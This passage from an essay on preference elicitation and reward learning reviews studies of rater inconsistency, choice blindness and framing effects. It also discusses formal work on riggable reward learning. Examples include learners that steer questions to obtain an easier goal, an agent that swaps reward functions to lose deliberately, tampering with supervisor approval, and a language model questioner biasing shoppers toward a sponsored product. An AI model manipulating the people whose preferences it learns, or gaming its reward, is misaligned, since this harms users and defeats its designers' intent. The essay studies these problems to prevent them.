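The other three pairs are more informative because the two requests in each were judged equivalent. Scores still differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. For two requests about finding weaknesses in software, the figure was 22.2%, but the average ratings were almost the same, at 48.2 and 49.3. Some people rated the first request higher and others the second, so averaging over many raters would remove most of the effect. For two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the figure was 24.2%, and the averages were 79.6 and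 64.7. If those requests really are equivalent, the wording shifted the average by about 15 points, and adding raters would not remove that shift. But a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference between ignoring alarms and disabling an automatic shutdown.

Ghafouri and colleagues then looked for the causes of inconsistency. Among the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, they found 44 in which a person had scored exactly the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. They sorted these by hand:

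| Kind of response | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection is not a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

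The sample is small, and the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency, so the table can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The sorting also involved a lot of interpretation. The researchers classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes because they could not think of any preference a person might have about a greeting. But a rater who found the greeting friendly on one occasion and a waste of time on another would have produced the same scores.

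### Whose ratings decide what is harmful

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, leaving out highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. For this analysis they measured inconsistency in another way. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated this ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ expected variance of their ratings in a random set of requests of the same size

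A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Raters with below-average ratios were stricter, by about 13 points on the harm scale. The researchers then simulated majority votes by drawing five raters at a time. Compared with votes among all raters, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% may combine these two numbers. If so, leaving out inconsistent raters reverses fewer verdicts than 18.6% would suggest.

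A high ratio is also not necessarily a fault. Someone who judges each request by how dangerous it is will give varied ratings within a theme and count as inconsistent, while someone who condemns every request that mentions self-harm will count as consistent. The verdicts clearly depend on whose ratings the developer uses, but the ratio gives little reason to think that the stricter verdicts are better.

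Consistent ratings can also mislead. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Each could give the same response the same score every time, but a developer who averaged the two raters' scores would be combining answers to different questions.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider several less worrying explanations of their results. They report that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which is evidence against carelessness as the explanation. A more sophisticated statistical model of rater error might account for the inconsistencies. The researchers accept this in part, since someone who picks reply A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a reward model can reasonably learn. But they object that the error model would not distinguish this person from someone with no preference, or from someone whose answers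 follow the wording. The errors might also average out in large datasets and have little effect on the finished chatbot. The researchers regard this as an open question, and they did not test whether filtering the ratings produces a better reward model.

### Repeated moral choices

Studies of moral choices provide better evidence about repeated answers, because researchers planned the repetition. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including how many years of life a transplant would give them, how many children depended on them and how much they used to drink. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and the same six came up twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two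 weeks.

On average, people departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone who tossed a coin each time would do so about 34% to 38% of the time, so most people were not just guessing. Answers were most stable when nearly every fact favoured the same patient and less stable when the facts pointed in different directions. People who took longer to answer were somewhat less stable, which suggests that haste was not the main reason answers changed.

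The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the positions of the two patients each time so that participants would not recognise the repeated comparisons. Some of the changed answers may therefore be due to order effects, like those pollsters find, rather than changes of mind.

Keswani and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact in each session. About a third of the participants had fairly stable answers and weights. Over time these people relied more heavily on the facts that mattered most to them. They may have been working out what they cared about, as Hoeffler and Ariely's students seemed to do with annoying noises, or they may have been getting tired. A slightly larger group had unstable answers and weights. A designer would want to follow someone who has thought again and ignore someone who is tired, but can't tell them apart from their choices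 alone.

The instability made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's answers, the models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since no model can predict random answers. But for the least stable group, errors also tended to grow with the number of questions since training, which randomness alone would not explain.

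*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and smaller study, used a similar design with ten daily sessions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in that study departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time on certain repeated comparisons, and more often on those they found difficult. Many also weighed the facts quite differently from one session to the next. Both studies asked members of the public about imaginary patients, and doctors who make such decisions regularly may answer more consistently.

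### Choices that people do not notice have changed

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used a method from research on choice blindness to test whether raters notice when someone else changes their answers. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had people choose between photographs of two faces, secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one, and asked for the reasons behind the choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. In later studies of moral attitudes, people noticed more of the swaps (33% to 50%). The swaps could also shift people's later choices between faces, and even their voting intentions, towards the answers they had wrongly accepted as their own.

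Wu recruited 50 people online to do a typical RLHF task. Each read 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better reply in each. After some choices, participants saw the chosen reply alone on a new page and were asked to justify their choice. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected reply instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people did not object to any.

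The raters were not always as fully deceived as this figure suggests. In 69 of the 200 cases, the reasons they gave fitted the reply they had originally chosen. In another 71, the reasons were too vague to fit one reply better than the other. Raters praised something specific to the reply they had rejected in only 42 cases. Some may have suspected a fault in the website and carried on.

The swap also came after the choice, so it cannot show that the original choice was wrong. In a real project, the developer would have recorded that choice before the swap. We would expect people to miss the swap if they had constructed their preference a moment earlier, but also if they had a mild, real preference and did not remember the wording of two similar texts. The experiment casts more doubt on having raters explain or confirm their choices as a possible remedy, because many would apparently confirm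 whatever the screen displayed.

Replacing the raters with language models does not clearly solve the problem. Wu told 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, that they had picked the reply they had actually rejected. Their earlier answers were still visible, and nine of the models almost always corrected the mistake. But when Wu described a model's choice correctly, said the other reply was much better and suggested reconsidering, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time.

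### Why errors in close calls do more damage

Wu also examined how unreliable choices affect a reward model. Wu took a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons between chatbot replies, reversed some of the labels that record which reply people preferred, and trained two fairly small reward models on the altered data.

Randomly reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on new comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies shrank much faster, halving when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss this decline.

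Which labels were wrong mattered even more. When Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons with the clearest winners, the smaller model disagreed with one trained on the original labels on 23% of new comparisons. When Wu reversed the closest 30% instead, disagreement rose to 40%, close to the 44% produced by reversing half of all labels at random. Wu's explanation is that close calls disproportionately influence what a reward model learns.

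This is a concern because people are least consistent about close calls, as in the kidney studies. The experiment is a worst case, though, because Wu reversed every close call. A rater with no preference would contradict the original label only about half the time, and a question that favoured, say, longer replies would reverse only the labels that had favoured shorter ones.

In a final test, Wu used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 chatbot replies. With half the labels reversed, the choices were no better than random, as judged by a model trained on the original labels. This was expected, because such labels contain no information about which reply is better. But the damaged model's own scores kept rising with more replies to choose from, so a developer who relied on them would have seen steady apparent improvement. Wu did not train a chatbot with the damaged models,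 and commercial reward models are usually much larger, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

### Changing how people express a preference

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately used the questioner's influence. They tried to get people to answer in the way a learner's response model already assumes, whereas designers usually try to make the model fit the way people answer.

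The researchers used a computer game in which a delivery van gains points for collecting coins and reaching its destination and loses points for moving. Participants learned the scoring, then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers considered two main rules for judging which route is better. Under the partial return rule, it is the one that has earned more points so far. Under the regret rule, it is the one that comes closer to the best possible play. The rules give different answers when, for example, one van has turned away from its destination to collect a coin and another has driven towards its destination but not yet arrived.

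The researchers tried three interventions. They displayed the relevant scores beside each route, trained people to apply one of the rules, or changed only the question. The table gives the percentage of choices that agreed with the rule they were trying to promote:

| Intervention | Rule promoted | Without intervention | With intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying scores | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
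| Displaying scores | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Replacing the ordinary question, "Which path do you prefer?", with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers about 10 points towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no clear effect, perhaps because people already tended to answer that way. Each group had only nine people, so one or two unusual participants could have affected these results considerably. In a later version of the game that involved chance, a question intended to promote a third rule significantly shifted answers towards regret instead. Designers can influence answers through wording, but they may not know in advance which way a new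 wording will shift them.

Most of the interventions also made the learner more likely to infer a reward function that led to nearly optimal play, when it assumed the rule that the researchers had promoted. But training people in partial return made the results worse.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences without altering the underlying reward function. This is plausible in the game, because everyone had learned the same scoring and the researchers excluded people who had not understood it. They also checked whether the interventions had merely taught people the scoring better. If so, one group's answers should have fitted both rules best, but none did. They concede that some of this learning may have occurred, but expect the effect to be small.

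The claim is harder to extend beyond the game, because people outside it aren't given scoring rules in advance. Suppose a system asks someone which of two careers has better immediate outcomes. If the person has never decided how much the near future matters compared with the distant future, the question may help to determine that weighting, which is part of the reward function the system is trying to learn.

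Even in the game, people sometimes gave answers they did not fully endorse. After training, participants rated how often they agreed with their rule on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return, although both groups followed their rule about 75% of the time. The researchers could check whether the learner had learned the right reward function because they had written it themselves. A designer working with real preferences would have no such check and would see only that the answers had become more orderly.

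### When a system chooses the next question

A system that chooses each question based on earlier answers faces a further difficulty if people's preferences change along the way. Keswani and colleagues (2024) simulated this with artificial respondents who compared pairs of patients or similar cases, and whose preferences changed once, after a set number of answers. They compared asking questions at random with two methods of choosing informative questions, one of which picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain.

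Before the respondent's preferences changed, both methods learned faster than random questioning. Afterwards, their performance depended on how complicated the choices were. When the cases differed in five respects, the information-gain method recovered and overtook random questioning within 20 comparisons on average, even if the preferences had changed completely. When the cases differed in ten respects and the preferences had changed completely, both methods did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the 50 comparisons, because they had chosen their questions to suit the old preferences.

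Keswani and colleagues also simulated two ways that answers could vary. In the first, respondents had fixed preferences but sometimes made mistakes, mostly when the options were close, and the information-gain method kept its advantage. In the second, respondents weighed the facts slightly differently each time, which is closer to constructing a preference for each question. The method's advantage then almost disappeared unless the variation was very small.

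In all these simulations, respondents' preferences changed or varied independently of what the system asked, so the results do not cover changes that the questions cause.

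## What a neutral questioning policy could be

A questioning policy can be neutral in at least four senses. In the strictest sense, the learner infers the same preference for a given person however it words, orders and selects its questions. This is procedure invariance applied to a learner, and a learning process with this property might be called policy-invariant.

A looser standard concerns only averages. A learning process is unriggable if what the learner expects to learn, before asking anything, is the same whatever it plans to ask, because then no plan makes a favoured conclusion more likely.

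A learning process is uninfluenceable if its result depends only on facts about the world, which the questions reveal but don't change. Such a process need not be policy-invariant, because the choice of questions can still affect how much the learner finds out. A learner that asks one poor question will end up less certain than one that asks ten good ones, even though neither changes the facts.

A questioning policy can also be neutral in the sense of being disinterested, meaning that the questioner chooses questions without regard to which answer the questioner would prefer. A polling firm that tosses a coin to choose between two wordings is disinterested, even if the wording changes the result.

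Policy-invariance implies uninfluenceability, which implies unriggability. Disinterestedness neither implies these properties nor follows from them.

Political philosophers have drawn similar distinctions about the state. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Alan Patten separates neutrality of intentions from neutrality of effects. Neutrality of intentions forbids policies that aim to favour one way of life. Neutrality of effects forbids policies that make one way of life more successful than its rivals, relative to some baseline. Patten thinks neutrality of intentions permits too much, because a government that established the majority religion only to strengthen the state's authority would count as neutral. Neutrality of effects permits almost nothing, since even basic liberties make it harder for boring and unpopular ways of life to flourish.

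Questioners face much the same dilemma. A disinterested questioner may still use loaded wording out of habit, but requiring policy-invariance rules out almost any question to a person whose preference is unsettled.

Patten's alternative is neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to give rival ways of life equal help. A town that opens a field to every team sport treats softball and cricket equally, even if it has too few cricketers for a proper game. A questioner could similarly give each side of a choice equal space. But equal space doesn't guarantee a balanced result, as Gaines found with the wording that stated both the lives saved and the deaths.

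### The child who asks a parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives exact definitions of "unriggable" and "uninfluenceable" for systems that learn a reward function while pursuing it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) had already described the underlying conflict. An agent that is still learning its future values also has current values to follow, which gives it a motive to manipulate the learning.

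In the 2020 model, a learner takes a fixed number of actions and makes an observation after each one. The full record of actions and observations is a history, h. The learner's policy, π, gives the probability of each action, and the environment, μ, gives the probability of each observation. The learner doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, ξ, over possible environments. A learning process, ρ, is a rule that assigns a probability P(R | h, ρ) to each reward function R once the history is complete. This definition is so broad that a rule can satisfy it even if its probabilities don't correspond to anything real.

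The main example is a child hesitating between two careers. The reward function R_B gives 10 for becoming a banker, and R_D gives 1 for becoming a doctor, because banking is the easier way to earn reward. The child's only action is to ask either the mother or the father, and the child then adopts whatever career that parent names.

There are four possible environments. Both parents might say banker, both might say doctor, or they might disagree in either of two ways. The rule for learning from the answer never changes, but its properties depend on what the child believes beforehand:

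| Child's prior | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say banker (1/2) or both say doctor (1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker and father says doctor, for certain | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

Under the prior on which the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and the child discovers it by asking either of them. Armstrong and colleagues express this with a second rule, η, which assigns reward functions to environments instead of histories. A learning process is uninfluenceable if some η satisfies this equation for every history and every reward function:

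P(R | h, ρ) = sum over all μ of P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The equation means that the learner is uncertain about the reward only because it doesn't know which environment it is in. Here η assigns banker to the environment where both parents say banker, and doctor to the one where both say doctor.

When all four combinations are equally likely, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so choosing whom to ask can't push the expected result in either direction. But no η fits this learning process. Suppose the child asks the mother and hears "banker". The process then gives banker a probability of 1, although two environments remain equally likely, and in one of them the father would have said doctor. η can average 1 across the two only if it gives banker a probability of 1 in both, including the one where the mother says banker and the father says doctor. If the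 child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning requires η to give doctor a probability of 1 in that same environment. It can't do both, so when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines which career is right, and no fact about the environment does.

If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, it chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this is not really learning.

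Their definition of "unriggable" uses an average of reward functions. If a history leaves banker and doctor equally likely, the average is (R_B + R_D)/2, a reward function that gives every outcome half its banker score plus half its doctor score. Write e(h) for the average after history h. The process is unriggable if the expected value of e(h) is the same for every policy, starting from any point in the interaction:

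sum over all h of P(h | history so far, π, ξ) × e(h) does not depend on π

Every uninfluenceable process passes this test. In such a process, the probability of a reward function after a history is an average of its probability in each environment, weighted by the learner's beliefs about which environment it is in. Evidence will change those beliefs, but if the learner updates correctly, their expected future value equals their present value, whatever the learner does next. So the expected probability of each reward function is the sum over environments of P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | history so far, ξ), which doesn't depend on the policy.

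### Giving up reward to get an easier goal

A learner of this kind judges a policy by the reward it expects the policy to earn, as scored by whichever reward function the learner ends up with. In the riggable case, asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child asks the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues then add a 1-point penalty for asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be right. Asking her is still worth 9, so the child still asks her. Yet this choice scores one point lower under either reward function. A banker's would give 10 for asking the father and 9 for asking the mother, and a doctor's would give 1 and 0. The child accepts this loss to end up with a goal that is easier to achieve.

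They call this sacrificing reward with certainty. One policy does this relative to another if, under every reward function the process might select, its best possible outcome is worse than the other's worst. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. They also prove that, conversely, any riggable process can be given different reward functions to select among, with its structure unchanged, so that the best policy does sacrifice reward with certainty. A riggable process with harmless rewards therefore has the same structural fault as one that leads to absurd behaviour.

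A reward learner restricted to a fixed questionnaire has far less scope for rigging than one that writes its own questions. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a riggable process as one that seems to learn a fact about the world, although the agent can manipulate that fact. In its example, a program asks a user for a secret password and benefits when the user enters the right one. The reply shows whether the user knows the password if the program can send only one fixed message. But a program that can send any message can tell the user the password before asking for it.

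### Exploiting an unriggable process

Unriggability doesn't rule out all manipulation. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the reward functions for white and black without swapping the sides, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins.

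The swap doesn't change the averages, because the agent has an even chance of getting each reward function either way. The process is therefore unriggable. But after a swap, the agent gets its reward when its opponent wins, and losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent has good reason to make the swap, which reverses what its designers wanted.

In a comment on Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Ryan Carey guessed that uninfluenceability resembles a requirement that a treatment have no effect on any individual, while unriggability resembles a requirement that it have no effect on average. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half equally has no average effect, but its effects still matter a great deal to them.

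Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse to the result that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable. For every unriggable process, they construct an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly with a different set of environments. The counterpart gives each observation the same probability as the original and has the same average reward function after every history, so the same policies are best for both.

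In the example with four equally likely combinations, one counterpart assigns (3/2)R_B − (1/2)R_D to the environment where both parents say "banker" and an equal mix of R_B and R_D to each environment where they disagree. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", the average of the reward functions for the two remaining environments is exactly R_B, as before. However, (3/2)R_B − (1/2)R_D doesn't represent what anyone in the example wants.

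*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more intuitive counterpart, in which a ghost has an opinion about the child's career and will possess whichever parent the child asks. Either parent would then give the ghost's answer, so there is a single fact to discover. The child is as likely to hear each answer as when the parents have independent opinions, and an observer who saw only the question and the reply could not tell the two cases apart.

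The two cases differ if the child learns more before asking. If there is a ghost and the child finds its diary, the child's expectations of the two parents change together, and the process remains uninfluenceable. If there is no ghost and the child finds the mother's diary, it may learn that she is likely to say banker while it still knows nothing about the father. The two kinds of disagreement are then no longer equally likely, so the process becomes riggable. According to the same post, a process that is unriggable but influenceable depends on a coincidence of probabilities, which further true information will generally break.

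### Two framings put to one person

Parents can disagree because they are different people, but framing experiments show that one person can give both answers. An adaptation of the example, which is not in the work of Armstrong and colleagues, replaces the two parents with two framings of one question. A system asks a person once whether they would prefer to be a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as its goal. The framings might differ in whether they mention a banker's salary before or after a doctor's usefulness. The system knows that people respond to the framings in different ways, and gives these weights to the possibilities:

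| How the person would answer | Weight | Under framing 1 | Under framing 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker under both | 0.3 | Banker | Banker |
| Banker only under framing 1 | 0.4 | Banker | Doctor |
| Banker only under framing 2 | 0.1 | Doctor | Banker |
| Doctor under both | 0.2 | Doctor | Doctor |

The system learns "banker" with probability 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 under framing 1 and 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 under framing 2. If the banker reward function again gives 10 and the doctor one gives 1, the expected reward is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 under framing 1 and 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 under framing 2. A system that maximises its expected reward will use framing 1, without lying or misrecording an answer.

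The system would choose framing 1 even if this lowered its reward under both reward functions. Suppose framing 1 takes longer to explain, which reduces the reward by 2 points under either function. Its expected value falls to 5.3, which is still higher than 4.6. The system then sacrifices reward with certainty, because it gets 8 instead of 10 by the banker's standard and −1 instead of 1 by the doctor's.

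The process is unriggable when the chance of learning "banker" is the same under both framings. That chance is 0.3 + b under framing 1 and 0.3 + c under framing 2, where b is the weight on "banker only under framing 1" and c is the weight on "banker only under framing 2". The two chances are equal only if b = c.

It is uninfluenceable only if both b and c are zero. Take a person who says "banker" under framing 1 and "doctor" under framing 2. If the system uses framing 1, it becomes certain of banker, so η would have to assign banker to this person. If it uses framing 2, it becomes certain of doctor, so η would have to assign doctor to the same person. If b is greater than zero, no η can assign both. The same argument applies to c. When both are zero, everyone gives the same answer under either framing, and there is a fact to discover.

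Suppose the middle weights were both 0.25. The chance of learning "banker" would be 0.55 under either framing, so the system would gain nothing by choosing one over the other. But the framing effects would cancel only on average, and half of the probability would still be on people whose recorded career depended on the framing.

The balance would also be fragile. If the system learned from the person's old messages that talk of salaries tends to sway them, the weights might move to 0.4 and 0.1, and the process would become riggable. A system that deals with the same person for months will probably pick up many such clues, which makes an accidental balance less likely to last.

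People who answer differently under the two framings may still have a real preference that one framing distorts. A designer who knew about the distortion could then replace the rule that takes every answer at face value with an uninfluenceable one. But if people construct the preference while answering, they have no earlier preference for η to assign to them.

One obvious compromise is to choose between the framings by coin toss. If the system must use each framing half the time, it learns "banker" with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. It can no longer favour the easier career, because it no longer chooses the framing. But if the coin selects framing 1 with probability p, the result is 0.4 + 0.3p, so the coin's designer can get any result from 0.4 to 0.7 by choosing p. If an even coin seems natural, that is only because someone settled on these two framings. Adding a third that closely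 resembled framing 1, and giving all three an equal chance, would move the result towards 0.7.

### Questioners with and without a stake in the answer

A learner that chooses questions purely for their information is as disinterested as a fair coin, but it can also favour one career. If it treats the person's answer as settling the matter, a framing's expected information gain is the uncertainty about what the person will say. That uncertainty is about 0.88 bits for framing 1, with odds of 70–30, and 0.97 bits for framing 2, with odds of 40–60. The learner will therefore use framing 2, which makes "doctor" the likelier result for a reason unrelated to careers.

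Conversely, a questioner with a stake in the answer can exploit even an uninfluenceable process. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who wants to convict a defendant and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to carry out but must by law report the result honestly.

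If the investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. It gives an incriminating result with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. After such a result, the probability of guilt is 0.3/0.6 = 50%, which is just enough for the judge to convict. After any other result, the judge knows that the defendant is innocent. So the judge convicts 60% of the time, even though 70% of defendants are innocent and the judge understands what the prosecutor is doing.

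No investigation can change whether the defendant is guilty. The judge's average belief in guilt stays at 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, as unriggability requires. The prosecutor gains because the verdict depends on whether the belief reaches a threshold, and an investigation can be designed to raise the belief just to that threshold.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a learner whose learning process is uninfluenceable has no incentive to rig its own goal. Its goal is to do well by whatever reward function turns out to be right, and poorly chosen questions would make that harder. A prosecutor, by contrast, wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Uninfluenceability does not protect against a questioner with some other interest, such as a shop.

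*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) simulated a shop of this sort. A language model asked an artificial customer one question about two products. The customer's preferences were fixed in advance, and it always answered honestly. Another program then recommended a product without knowing which one was sponsored. Li compared three instructions for the questioning model. The first was to ask about a useful trade-off. The second added that the platform would benefit from sales of the sponsored product, but that the model should remain helpful. The third was to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out the rival's.

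Across 40 test cases, the program recommended the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions and after the mild commercial instruction, but 70% of the time after the targeted one. Compared with neutral questions, the targeted ones made the recommendation worse for the customer in 12 cases and better in none. A recommender that updated by Bayes' rule was affected to a similar degree, so faulty reasoning by a language model doesn't explain the result.

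For example, two customers choosing between two pairs of headphones were asked whether comfort or battery life mattered more. Product B was more comfortable, but product A was excellent on a feature that the question did not mention. One customer cared mostly about that feature and the other mostly about comfort. Both truthfully answered "comfort", and both were advised to buy B. By Li's scoring, B was much better than A for the customer who cared mostly about comfort (0.80 against 0.53) and much worse for the other (0.53 against 0.76).

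A language model that checked 20 of the targeted conversations rated every recommendation as consistent with the customer's answer, including five that were clearly poor choices. When the same model rated how well the questions covered the trade-off, it rated all 20 conversations as inadequate. Audits of such a system therefore have to examine the questions as well as how the system used the answers.

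The products and customers were all invented, and the harmful questions came from an explicit instruction to be one-sided. The mild incentive changed nothing, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary commercial assistants behave this way. Still, it shows that the choice of question can harm people even when they have settled preferences and state them accurately. If people form their preferences while being asked, a one-sided questioner would have another way to influence them.

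Designers can try to build disinterestedness into the learning algorithm. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) considers agents that learn from a supervisor's approval and can tamper with it. Its two algorithms separate the collection of feedback from the action being evaluated, so an action is not rewarded for corrupting its own feedback. This leaves open how an honest question affects a supervisor who has not yet made up their mind.

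### Learning what the person would have said

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer chooses a fixed default policy, and the learner tries to work out what it would have learned by following that policy, though it is free to act differently in the meantime.

They give the example of an agent instructed to pursue the goal that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. Its learning process is uninfluenceable, since it can't change the past. An agent instructed to pursue whatever goal the envelope contains an hour from now can write its own. If the instruction is instead to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on, the agent can still write a note, but the note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

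Formally, the repair defines a new η from the old learning process ρ:

P(R | η, μ) = sum over all h of P(h | default policy, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

For each environment, this formula averages the old process's output over the histories that the default policy would have produced. The right-hand side does not include the agent's actual policy, so the result depends only on the environment.

Suppose framing 1 is the default in the example with two framings. The goal is now whatever the person would have said under framing 1, even if the system uses framing 2. Under framing 2, the answer "doctor" no longer shows that doctor is right. It could come from someone who always says doctor (weight 0.2) or someone who would have said banker under framing 1 (weight 0.4), so the probability that banker is right is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. If the answer is "banker", that probability is 0.3/0.4, or three-quarters.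 The answer is "doctor" 60% of the time and "banker" 40% of the time, so the expected probability that banker is right is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.7. It is also 0.7 under framing 1, so the system can't gain by steering.

If the default is framing 2, the same calculation gives 0.4 under either framing. The repair moves the choice between 0.7 and 0.4 from the system to whoever sets the default.

The experiments in the same article depend on a default in the same way. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid with a pile of money, a stethoscope and the two parents. Under the banker reward function, reaching the money earned 10 points, and under the doctor one, reaching the stethoscope earned 1. Every step cost 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent treated both careers as equally likely to be right. The father stood next to the starting square, and the mother was two squares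 away on the other side. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so her answer defined the correct reward:

| What the agent believed | What the ordinary agent did | Its score by its own standard | Its score by the mother's answer | Score of the repaired agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Avoided both parents and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
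| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father and did as he said | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, but on either career | Asked the father and did as he said | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The repair corrected two faults that the ordinary agent showed when it already knew what the parents would say. When the mother was certain to say banker, the ordinary agent walked over to hear her say so, because only a spoken answer could give it the easier goal. The repaired agent went straight to the money. When both parents were certain to say doctor, the ordinary agent avoided them, since asking would have left it with the harder goal.

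The result for four equally likely combinations is less clear-cut. The ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer, and its score of 2.45 is low only because the mother's answer defined success. If the default had been to ask the father, the same behaviour would have scored 5.2 and been exactly right. With a mother who says banker and a father who says doctor, the ordinary agent's score would have dropped from 9.5 to −0.5 without any change in its behaviour. The experiments show that the repaired agent pursues the goal the default sets, but they don't show which default is right.

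Uninfluenceability doesn't settle that question either. *Reward function learning the learning process* points out that a process that never learns anything is uninfluenceable, and so is one that finds out what an adult wants and then does the opposite. In its main example, a robot can ask either an adult or an infant whether to cook or wash. "Do what the infant says" is just as uninfluenceable as "do what the adult says", even though the infant answers at random.

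The most natural neutral default is what would have happened if nobody had switched the system on. This works when people would have written down a goal anyway, but someone who constructs a preference only when asked would have had none to write down. For constructed preferences, the default therefore has to include some question, with a particular wording, time and place.

These details can matter a great deal. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a person whose price for a small violin depends on whether it is morning, midday or evening, and on whether the description includes the accurate word "handmade". A designer might average all the prices, give more weight to the evening ones because there are fewer of them, or decide that the person is most truly themselves at midday. Armstrong thinks the person's views about their own preferences should guide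 the choice.

He adds that a system could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed and "tainted" further answers. This makes the repair hard, since the system usually can't observe what the person would have said under a framing it did not use. It would have to estimate this from the person's other answers or from other people, and correct statistically for framing. A designer who makes the first answer the default also takes a side in a dispute over whether the later answers are the tainted ones. A reader of the post questioned this, since opinions usually become more valid as people think longer.

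A default can also make a system keep relying on an answer that the person has had good reason to change. Suppose framing 2 leads someone to remember that they faint at the sight of blood, and they drop the idea of becoming a doctor. If they would not have remembered this under the default framing, the repaired system will treat their new answer only as evidence of what they would have said without remembering it. The repair protects people from manipulation by discounting every effect of the system's questions, including the helpful ones. Standards that measure influence against a baseline have the same problem.

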